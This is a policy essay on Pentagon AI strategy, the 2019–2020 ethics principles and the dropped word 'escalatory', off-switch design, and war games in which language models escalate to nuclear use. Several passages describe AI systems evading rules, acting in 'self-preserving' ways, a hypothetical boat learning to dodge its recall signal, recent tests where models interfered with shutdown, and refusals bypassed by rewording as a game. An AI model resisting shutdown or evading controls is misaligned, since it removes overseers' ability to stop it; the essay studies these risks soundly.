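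Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) compared parts of the strategy to a startup's pitch deck. It quoted Charlotte Stanton of Carnegie on the "obvious tension" between the slow work of developing ethical principles and the rapid experimentation the strategy also favored. NSI (2019), a national security institute at George Mason University, published generally favorable reactions from its experts, but one, Bryson Bort, saw the same conflict.

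A Pentagon official answered this concern in Defense One's *The Pentagon's First AI Strategy Will Focus on Near-Term Operations — and Safety* (2019), arguing that putting AI into real operations would force commanders to think harder about ethics and safety than they would if the technology were still distant. This is fairly persuasive for dangers a commander can see, such as a targeting aid that confuses trucks with tanks, but less so for escalation. A commander trying out a new tool has little reason to work out how it might interact with a rival's software, and may not know enough about that software to try.

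Other specialists welcomed the chapter but doubted that the Department would follow through on it. In CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), Paul Scharre was encouraged that ethics and safety formed a major pillar, but warned that the strategy was "unexecutable" without enough funding. The summary outlined no new funding. Michael Horowitz, who later led the revision of Directive 3000.09, thought that addressing safety properly would take sustained investment and attention from senior officials.

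Publishing a chapter on AI safety was probably unusual for a military in early 2019, and the Department deserves some credit for it. None of the CNAS or NSI experts made this comparison with other militaries or mentioned accidental escalation.

Arms control advocates raised a different objection. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry* (2019) questioned the claim that more precise AI would protect civilians, since governments with precise weapons can still choose to hit a school bus. It called for binding international law prohibiting weapons outside human control.

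### What came of the promises

The Department kept its promise of ethical principles fairly quickly. The Defense Innovation Board delivered its proposals in October 2019, after 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings (Klare, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, 2019), and the Pentagon adopted a version in February 2020. The principles have outlasted the strategy that called for them. *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy does not mention ethical use. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research head, said in February 2026 that adherence to the principles was still very much in place (Defense One, 2026).

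Progress on testing was slower. The JAIC asked the RAND Corporation for an independent assessment. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) drew on 68 interviews in government and 34 in industry and academia. They concluded that AI testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, particularly in safety-critical systems, though they noted that the problem was not unique to the Pentagon. They also found that the JAIC lacked the authority and resources it needed, and could not see enough of other offices' work. Their recommendations included a testing budget for every funded AI project.

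The military services wrote their own AI plans to accompany the strategy. A Navy official told GAO that the Navy's plans left out risk because the service had not fielded enough AI to have the necessary data. Lack of data is a reasonable excuse for not knowing how often a system fails, but the Navy could have considered how its systems might interact with another navy's before fielding any.

By March 2022 the Pentagon planned to close the JAIC within months and hand its work to the new Chief Digital and AI Office. CNAS (2025) was still calling for a testing framework across the whole force. At the study's launch, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the JAIC's first director, warned that rushing AI into the field for fear of losing to China was risky, because the military would discover in battle that systems did not work as intended (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling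 Test as Well as Tactics*). The 2018 strategy encourages that fear with its argument about the consequences of not adopting AI.

Talks with rivals proved harder still. CSET's *Great powers must talk to each other about AI* suggested that military-to-military discussions of AI safety might grow out of other contacts, and proposed adding the subject to existing talks with China and Russia on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security, which commits neither military to anything. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out of those meetings, after the two teams found they needed parallel glossaries to be sure they understood each other. Six years after the summary's release, CNAS (2025) was still recommending a comprehensive set of risk-reduction and crisis-management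 mechanisms with China and Russia.

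## The AI ethics principles of 2019 and 2020: how the word "escalatory" was removed

The 2018 AI Strategy mentioned miscalculation but offered no way to stop a machine that was making a crisis worse. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board recommended a set of AI ethics principles, one of which said the Pentagon should be able to switch off AI systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted that principle in February 2020 without the word "escalatory".

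Klare reported that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis requested the principles in 2018 after some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven. Pentagon leaders needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance. They started the project for this reason, not because they worried about accidental war. The board began with 25 draft principles and settled on five: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Federal News Network, *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*). Only the governable principle dealt with autonomous systems taking unintended and possibly lethal action (Klare 2020, *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*).

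### Three versions of the governable principle

Klare quoted part of the draft in his report on the Defense Innovation Board's public meeting of October 31, 2019. He was involved in the process himself, as the board lists him among the experts it consulted, and his organization, the Arms Control Association, had sent the board a formal statement. The later versions come from the board's published recommendations and the Pentagon's announcement.

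| Part of the principle | Draft | Approved October 31, 2019 | Adopted February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system should detect and avoid | Unintended harm and disruption | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Who or what switches it off | Not specified | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Not specified |
| What the off switch is for | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

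### The argument over the off switch

The board members argued about who should be able to stop a system, not about escalation. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), seven members took part in the discussion, which "swirled around the 'off switch question'". Technical difficulties made the discussion harder, and Danny Hillis, the computer theorist who had raised the issue, was taking part by phone.

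According to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, Hillis told the meeting that AI systems could develop behavior their designers found very hard to predict, and that systems he had tried to govern had found "very tricky ways around the rules". Federal News Network quoted him as saying that some of this behavior was "kind of self-preserving". He therefore wanted the principle to state explicitly that a human could reliably deactivate every Pentagon AI system.

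Eric Schmidt, the board's chairman and a former chief executive of Google, proposed that either a human or an automatic system could do the deactivating, as Defense Daily (2019) reported. The board accepted this wording, and the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) describes the vote on the principles as unanimous. Michael McQuade, who had led the discussion, told reporters afterward that whether a machine or a person deactivated the system mattered less than that it was deactivated.

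Klare presented the amendment as a tightening, because some members thought the draft left too much to chance. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) called it a compromise, which seems more accurate. The draft did not specify who had to be able to stop a system, so a program with only an automatic cutoff could have met it. The same program could meet the approved version, because "human or automated" requires only one of the two. The approved version therefore lacked the guarantee Hillis had asked for, although he did get the word "human" added.

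The wording can also be read more strongly to mean that every system needs a switch that works both manually and automatically. Federal News Network summarized the recommendation in roughly this way. It also reported Schmidt's remark that giving up human control would cross a line, which fits the stronger reading better than the literal one.

### What the Pentagon changed

Esper's version was firmer in one respect. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed that systems "should be designed" to be governable, while the Department of Defense wrote that it "will design and engineer" them that way. The department's phrase "unintended consequences" is also broader than the Board's "unintended harm or disruption", and could include a rival's decision to put its forces on alert.

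The Department dropped "human or automated", so the adopted principle, like the draft, does not specify who must be able to stop a system. Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, told reporters the adopted principle meant that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. Hillis had wanted the words to rule out a system that no person could stop, but the adopted text does not rule one out.

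Removing "escalatory" didn't change the literal scope of the principle, since "behavior" already includes escalatory behavior, but it could considerably change how systems are tested. An engineer working from the board's version would have to ask what escalation might look like in a particular system and how to detect it. Under the Pentagon's version, the same engineer could reasonably stop after testing for software crashes and misidentified trucks.

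The Pentagon lost more by removing "escalatory" if the board's phrase is read less literally. "Unintended escalatory behavior" could also mean behavior that escalates a conflict without anyone wanting it to, even when the system works as designed. For example, an uncrewed vessel might follow a rival's submarine for days, as programmed, until the rival decides that the Americans are preparing to sink it. The Navy would have intended the behavior but not the escalation. The board's wording arguably covers this case, but the adopted wording does not because it ties the off switch to "unintended behavior".

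The Pentagon could fairly reply that the rival's alarm is an "unintended consequence", which the system should be able to detect and avoid. However, it is hard to see how a vessel would detect a foreign admiral's alarm. If the vessel has an off switch, the Navy can use it for any reason. Removing "escalatory" therefore makes little difference to the hardware, but it affects what the Department has to watch for.

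Navy Times reported that Shanahan described most of the differences from the board's recommendations as lawyers' changes to make the language appropriate for the Department, and said they kept the recommendations' "spirit and intent". He also argued that the Pentagon had sometimes gone further than the board. For example, the traceable principle now required "relevant personnel", not only technical experts, to understand AI systems. The Department's announcement gives no reasons for the rewording, and neither Navy Times nor Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reported any official reason for dropping "escalatory". The deletion is therefore weak evidence about what the Department thought of escalation.

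The Pentagon made two smaller edits that affect the same risks. In the board's version of the responsible principle, human beings remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems. The Pentagon left out "outcomes", which would include an accidental war. In the reliable principle, it replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". Robustness usually means that a system keeps working when conditions are unfamiliar or hostile, as they would be in a crisis. An effective system may do its normal job very well but fail in those conditions.

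### What the board wrote about escalation

The Defense Innovation Board chose the word "escalatory" deliberately. The long supporting document it published with its principles discusses escalation in several places. The board feared that time pressure would lead the military to deploy systems it poorly understood. Accidents, mistaken engagements or interactions between closely linked systems could then cause international instability, including a "flash war". The term comes from "flash crash", a sudden collapse in market prices as trading programs react to one another faster than people can follow.

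As well as weapons, the board's account covers systems that help commanders plan and make decisions, most of which fall outside Directive 3000.09. The board thought that using machine learning in offensive cyber operations and in automated retaliation for hacking would add to the danger. It also expected AI to make intentions harder to read, because a government can signal resolve with a military exercise that its rival can see, but software capabilities are much less visible. The board described escalation as an old problem that AI might make worse.

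The board mentions catastrophe in a different context, warning that if the United States failed to deter its rivals, the result could be "potentially catastrophic destabilizing and escalatory dynamics". As in much of the 2018 strategy, the danger here is looking weak. The flash-war passage is about the danger of fielding systems in haste, so guarding against one danger can make the other worse.

The board suggested that the Pentagon consider "circuit breakers" for AI systems with a foreseeable risk of unintentional escalation, similar to the trading halts that American regulators require stock exchanges to impose when prices hit preset thresholds. Its examples were limits on the types or amount of force a system may use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and several layers of authorization. The circuit breakers were meant to preserve "off-ramps", the political or diplomatic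 steps that let leaders back out of a confrontation. These steps usually take time to work out and communicate, and fast-moving AI systems could leave leaders too little time.

None of these measures is in the principle. The board also recommended that the Pentagon's policy office and its Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, invest in research on AI's "escalatory dynamics" and its effects on strategic stability. Even if Esper had kept the board's wording, most of what the board wrote about escalation would have remained in a supporting document with no official force.

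In a footnote, the board also described a 2019 proposal by two scholars associated with the Air Force for an AI-based nuclear command system resembling Perimeter, Russia's "dead hand". It noted that academics and senior defense leaders were seriously skeptical of the idea. Shanahan and former Deputy Secretary Robert Work had both said publicly that they personally thought the United States should not deploy such a system. Elsewhere, the board praised the safety record of the Navy's nuclear reactors as a model for engineers, but added that it was not arguing for AI in the nuclear enterprise.

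In discussing more advanced AI, the board listed a system's ability to modify itself among the possible sources of failure. It said that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" were "not unreasonable". But it did not recommend that the Pentagon be able to disable every AI system completely. The military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and the board thought that holding AI to a higher standard could constrain the Department.

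This argument works for a missile, which flies for minutes and, even if nobody can recall it, does a limited amount of damage in a place that someone chose. It is less convincing for software that runs for months, learns from new data and is connected to other systems.

### When an off switch works

The governable principle is the Pentagon's most direct response to loss of control. But an off switch helps only if someone notices the misbehavior in time to act, the command reaches the system, and the system does not resist it.

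McQuade recognized that detection had to come first, and told reporters that the Pentagon needed a way to know when a system was doing something unintended. This is fairly easy when a drone flies in circles, but much harder when an intelligence tool warns of an attack. The Defense Innovation Board conceded that for predictive systems there may be no "ground truth" to check the output against. The officer reading the warning can't tell whether it is correct or a false alarm, and so has no obvious reason to switch the tool off.

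The board wanted AI systems to detect when they were operating outside the conditions they were built for, and then either consult an operator or stop. That would help with unfamiliar data, but not when each system behaves normally and the problem comes from how they interact. The board wrote that testing all the ways in which layers of AI systems might interact "may in fact be impossible". An automatic monitor has the same weakness, since it detects only what it has been set up to detect. The word "escalatory" would have been most useful here, as an instruction to look for signs of a worsening crisis.

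Suppose two countries' cyber-defense programs mistake each other's scans for attacks and respond automatically. Each may damage the other's networks before an officer finishes reading the first alert. The best argument for Schmidt's amendment is that a human off switch is too slow for this. An automatic cutoff could act in time, but someone has to set its thresholds in advance, without knowing what the crisis will look like.

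The comparison with the stock market is also limited because an exchange can stop trading for everyone, while the Pentagon can stop only its own systems, which might leave American forces exposed while the rival's systems carry on. Commanders would be reluctant to set the thresholds low, and a rival who discovered them might trip them on purpose. The board's other suggestions are more promising because limiting the force a system can use, or keeping cyber systems apart, reduces the damage even if nobody reacts in time.

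A person can switch off a distant system only if the command reaches it. Klare reported that the Arms Control Association had urged the board to recommend that autonomous systems deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators. Neither the board's version of the principle nor the Pentagon's includes this rule. An automatic cutoff for unintended behavior is not a substitute, because a patrol boat can lose its link while still behaving as intended, in which case the cutoff would not trigger and nobody could stop the boat.

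The proposed rule has a serious drawback, though. If every American system shut down on losing contact, an enemy could disable them all by jamming their communications. Shutting down a ship's missile defense may also endanger the ship more than letting it run unsupervised. The sensible response to a lost link depends on the system. A patrol boat could return to port, and a surveillance drone could land. The governable principle does not require designers to choose any such fallback.

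The off switch also needs protection. An enemy who takes over the link may be able to block the shutdown command or send a false one, so the switch may be one of the first things to fail in a hostile takeover. Each remote switch the Pentagon installs gives an enemy another target.

A machine could show the self-preserving behavior that worries Hillis without having feelings or a wish to live. Nobody programmed the patrol boat in the earlier example to steer out of reach of its recall signal. It learned to because a recall would have cut short the patrol time that earned it rewards.

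The board knew of research on this problem, known as safe interruptibility. This research aims to let operators interrupt a learning system without distorting what it learns, so that the boat gains nothing by staying out of range. The board cited work showing that systems trained by reward could learn to behave optimally despite interruptions, and further work extending the idea to several systems at once. It also admitted that this was "no easy task" and recommended designing for safe interruption only "where appropriate".

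Milo Medin, a board member from Google, told reporters about a simpler safeguard, according to Federal News Network. A separate processor or piece of hardware would supervise the AI and make sure it never did certain things. The supervisor can be on board, so it needs no communications link, and if the AI cannot alter it, tricks the AI has learned for evading a recall signal will not help. But the designer must know what to forbid, and Hillis complained that designers often don't. Medin thought cyber operations would be harder, because linked systems can have consequences that are difficult to understand. Software that runs on many networked computers also can't be stopped by switching off one machine.

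This could sound speculative in 2019, but in controlled tests in 2025 and 2026, some advanced AI models worked around restrictions or interfered with attempts to shut them down. These tests do not show that a fielded military system would do the same, but they make it unreasonable to assume that a system will always shut down when told to.

Even when all these conditions hold, the principle covers only the ability to switch a system off. McQuade told Defense Daily that when a system shows unintended behavior "you have to deactivate it", but neither version of the principle requires that. The adopted text makes the Department build in the ability, but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for watching the system or deciding when to switch it off. A commander who sees a tool behaving oddly during a standoff, and keeps it running because it is the only one available, has not clearly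 violated the principle.

### Who would enforce the principles

Officials told reporters in February 2020 that the Pentagon would not field AI that failed to meet the principles, according to Nextgov. They acknowledged that they still had to work out who would be responsible at each stage between software development and fielding. The AI Executive Steering Group was to write the detailed guidance, but the officials would not name its members or say who was leading the work. Shanahan had in mind "non-obligatory language in contracts" that would ask companies how they planned to follow the principles. He did not suggest enforcement at the outset.

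Arms control advocates had wanted stronger restrictions, and one critic quoted by PBS worried about "ethics-washing". Klare reported that Shanahan said at the time that writing the principles "was the easy part" and that the hard part was understanding where to apply them. The Responsible AI Pathway took up that work in 2022.

The Defense Innovation Board had wanted its proposals to carry more authority from the start. It recommended a senior committee, reporting to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to ensure that the Department's AI projects were consistent with the principles. It also wanted the JAIC to classify military uses of AI by risk, so that mature, low-risk applications could move quickly while more dangerous ones received more scrutiny. A tool that predicts engine failures would face very different requirements from one that predicts a rival's attack, even though the wording of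 the governable principle is the same for both.

Congress returned to the idea of a senior committee in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, with a provision on a Pentagon steering committee for advanced AI. The board had left open whether the military should field AI systems that it cannot completely disable, which would be an obvious first question for such a committee.

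## What advisers and war games said about AI and escalation

Others besides the Defense Innovation Board warned the Pentagon about accidental war. In April 2018, two months before the Pentagon approved its first AI strategy, the RAND Corporation published Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a later RAND war game on autonomous forces. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence included a chapter on the subject in its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021). The officials who drafted the Pentagon's 2022 and 2023 documents could have read all three texts, which therefore fairly indicate what those documents could have said.

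### How AI could widen a conflict

In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, a paper for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, Davis (2019) pointed out that a force is harder to hit if it moves faster than its enemy. Commanders on both sides therefore have good reason to let software shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. But the people who could stop the fighting don't get any faster, so the first exchange of fire may be over before a president learns that it has begun.

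Autonomous systems can also escalate in response to each other. Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, both claim a reef and patrol it with uncrewed boats. Blue's navy programs its software to keep one more boat at the reef than Red has there, and Red's navy happens to choose the same rule. The programs take turns counting the boats and responding, two minutes apart. Red has two boats at the reef when Blue's software makes its first count.

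| Minutes after the first count | Blue's boats | Red's boats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 11 | 12 |

If a second rule makes each side's boats switch on their targeting radars when more than ten rival boats are present, both fleets will be aiming at each other after twenty minutes. An admiral who first looks at the screen then will see a dozen armed boats ready to fire, and may reasonably conclude that the other government has decided to attack.

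Neither side's software has malfunctioned, so the Pentagon's "governable" principle offers little help. Blue's software would also pass a test against a rival whose numbers never change, because if Red kept two boats at the reef, Blue would send three and stop. A cap would help. If Blue never sent more than six boats, the build-up would end with six Blue boats and seven Red ones. Blue would have to accept being outnumbered by one, but it wouldn't need Red's agreement or any knowledge of Red's code.

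Signals are harder to read when vessels have no crew. A government that sends sailors to a disputed reef shows that it will risk lives there. Sinking an uncrewed boat kills nobody, so a rival's leaders may expect a mild response, and they may be wrong. Attempts to calm a confrontation can also fail. When a captain slows and turns away to offer the other side a way out, another captain would probably recognize the offer, but software that tracks only distance and speed might miss it.

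An enemy could use false data to start the same process deliberately. It could hack a system, feed its sensors misleading inputs such as decoys, or "poison" its training data by slipping bad examples into it. Requiring a person to approve the system's advice is a weak safeguard against this if that person sees only the advice and not the data behind it.

The last danger is that AI could make hidden nuclear weapons easier to find. A country deters a nuclear attack by making sure that some of its weapons would survive one and could strike back. Accurate missiles threaten launchers in fixed silos, so the United States, Russia and China have put weapons on submarines or on mobile launchers that are hard to find. AI could help locate them by combing through images and other sensor data. If leaders believe a rival can track most of their mobile missiles, they may fear losing them by waiting. They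 may then disperse the missiles or prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack, and the rival may mistake these steps for preparations to strike first.

Geist and Lohn stressed that this could happen even if the tracking didn't work, as long as the other side thought it did. They suggested that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. They saw signs of this fear in Russia's investment in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that Russia would probably have to launch while an attack was still under way.

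### RAND's workshops on AI and nuclear war

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, which looked ahead to 2040. At the first, 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, imagined future nuclear rivalries and looked for uses of AI that might interest the countries involved. At the second, 19 people, including prominent AI researchers and nuclear weapons experts, debated what AI could do. The third asked 15 people, most of them from the policy world, how they would respond. They included representatives of the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so some Pentagon officials heard these arguments a year before the Department approved its AI strategy.

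The participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability, but not on how or why. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could find and track an enemy's launchers. Another group, which included a leading expert on generating fake data with neural networks, thought the launchers' owners could always fool the system. If the second group was right, AI's vulnerability to deception is partly beneficial, because it helps keep retaliatory forces safe.

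Experts also disagreed about AI advisers. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI could advise leaders on at least some questions of escalation without being connected to the launchers. An adviser that worked well might reduce human error and make miscalculation less likely. But many of the experts worried that an enemy could subvert even a very capable one. Johnson (2020) argued more firmly that such tools would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human empathy, creativity and intuition. His claim seems too strong as a general rule, since intuition has also led people into wars, but it is a good reason not to judge an adviser by accuracy alone.

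Workshops collect opinions without testing them. Geist and Lohn acknowledged that the AI engineers at their workshops were probably more interested in safety than is typical in their field, so the discussions may have given too little weight to the view that AI will change nuclear strategy very little.

### RAND's war game with autonomous forces

In RAND's war game, human players used AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict and could choose how much autonomy to give them. According to Wong and colleagues, players changed these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The signal works only if the rival can see the setting and interprets it correctly. A rival may see a switch to full autonomy as a threat when the player meant only to show resolve.

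The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. More reassuringly, they found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

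The researchers called their study exploratory. A single war game can show that a path to escalation exists, but it can't show how often real forces would take it, and different players might have made different choices. A stronger design would repeat the game and vary one thing at a time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games along these lines, run in early 2023 as a randomized trial that varied how much experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's use of AI.

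RAND recommended evaluating the "escalatory potential" of new systems and new operating concepts, the plans for how forces will fight with them, and this advice didn't depend on how likely the escalation was. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would have been a natural place for this evaluation. When the Department rewrote the directive three years later, it added several items to the checklist for autonomous weapons but did not include escalatory potential.

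### The commission's chapter on AI-enabled warfare

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, who also led the Defense Innovation Board, and its vice chairman was former Deputy Secretary Robert Work.

The commission warned about escalation more plainly than the Pentagon had in either the 2018 summary or the ethics principles. It said that the unchecked global use of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". It named three causes: systems that do not perform as intended, untested interactions between systems on the battlefield, and signals that people or machines misread. It also expected AI to speed up warfare and leave less time for de-escalation.

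The commission, however, worried mainly about other countries' weapons. It judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures, including Directive 3000.09, could ensure that American systems were safe and reliable, and it found little evidence of equally rigorous procedures in Russia or China. The commission may well be right about testing, but two well-tested systems can still react to each other in ways that lead toward a fight, as at the reef.

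#### Why it rejected a ban

The commission opposed a global treaty prohibiting AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, and gave three reasons. Countries had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which governments would refuse to allow. A ban would mainly restrain the United States and its allies, because Russia and China would probably not keep their promises.

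It also rejected a requirement for a person to authorize every step of an attack. It argued that such a rule might lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons that do more damage to their surroundings.

The argument from verification is strong, but the commission applied it selectively. It recommended that nuclear powers promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, and admitted that nobody could verify that promise either. Its best defense is that the United States would lose almost nothing if others broke the nuclear promise, but might lose a great deal by giving up autonomous weapons. The commission was open to narrower agreements, including limits on particular technologies if countries found a way to verify them. It wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to research verification methods, such as weapons that produce tamper-proof records of their operation for inspectors.

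#### Only humans should authorize nuclear use

The commission asked the United States to state publicly that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and to include that statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review. It saw this as existing US policy, under which the decision requires the President's explicit authorization. It also wanted the United States to press Russia and China for the same commitment, and to organize international pressure if they refused.

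The commission suggested that promises not to automate a nuclear response could be useful even if nobody could check them. It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something risky because it fears the other will. A country might automate its nuclear response because it suspects its rival of doing so. If promises reduce that suspicion, each side has less reason to automate. The commission conceded in a note that this would not work on leaders who automate because they trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order.

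Accounts of Russia's "dead hand" system differ, which makes it hard to know what needs fixing. The commission cited public reports that Russia once installed such a system to automate launch authorization. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders seem to have rejected the fully automatic version in favor of one that would pass launch authority to field commanders and always keep a human in the loop.

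The proposed commitment was also narrow. In another note, the commission said that AI should help with early warning, including by combining sensor data to rule out false detections. That could make false alarms rarer, but a President who acted on one would not break the commitment.

#### Talks and confidence-building measures

The commission recommended adding AI and crisis stability to the existing Strategic Security Dialogue between the United States and Russia, and creating an equivalent with China. It noted that China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade but had recently shown more interest in discussing military AI. The talks would cover how unsafe systems could cause escalation and where each side saw a risk of a conventional war growing rapidly.

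These talks could lead to practical measures, such as an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which would set rules for how autonomous military systems behave. At the reef, such an agreement might fix a minimum distance between boats or ban targeting radars. Another proposed measure was "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop systems from escalating in specific situations unless a human intervened. They resemble the Defense Innovation Board's circuit breakers, except that rivals would agree to install them together, so neither would be exposed by stopping alone.

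The commission also called for standards of practice with allies and for research on ways to stop sophisticated autonomous weapons from spreading. It suggested sharing some of these safeguards with Russia and China, as the United States had shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

### What the Pentagon accepted

The commission's nuclear recommendation most clearly matches what the Pentagon published later, since the October 2022 posture review included a promise about human control. This does not prove that the commission influenced the review, because the promise largely restated what officials already considered US policy.

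The Pentagon also continued to oppose a ban, but the commission was endorsing the government's existing position. The influence of the recommendations on allied standards and on preventing unauthorized use is similarly hard to trace, because the 2018 strategy had already promised to work on global guidelines and Directive 3000.09 had included rules on unauthorized parties since 2012.

The proposals aimed most directly at escalation did worse. The talks the commission recommended also needed the State Department and two foreign governments, so the Pentagon is not solely to blame for their slow progress. But it could have adopted tripwires for its own systems without anyone else's agreement, and the 2023 directive does not include them.

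### Language models as players

Most of the early warnings rested on expert judgment, because no AI could convincingly play a national leader. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play that role, so researchers can now describe a crisis to a model, ask what it would do and repeat the exercise thousands of times.

The first results appeared in 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China.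 The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' behavior changed when the scenario did.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran war games in which AI models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of the three models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

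On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps more extreme. Only the affected player was told that the change was accidental.

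At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the rival's homeland. The models differed considerably:

| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
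| reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice but never chose it. Both times, an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

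The most useful result for anyone testing military software is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of games without one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, but a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have thought the model fairly safe.

#### A benchmark with far lower rates

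*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios written by experts. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each prompt to every model five times, which produced 380,560 responses.

Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. Every model chose to use them in less than 2 percent of responses.

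This figure and Payne's 95 percent measure different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at any point. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 percent. Repetition alone could therefore account for a large part of the gap. The rest is probably because players in a game respond to each other's moves and are trying to win.

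The benchmark's other main finding was that the models answered inconsistently. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoided calling this bias because countries do have different nuclear doctrines.

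Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on one fixed scenario and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to answer a direct question may therefore not protect against the same question worded differently.

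### Does simulated play predict real decisions?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argued that games between language models are not really war games. War games are meant to study how people think under pressure, and a game without people yields data only about the models. They were not surprised that the models escalated, because the public literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve and much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and a model trained on their statements would learn the exaggeration.

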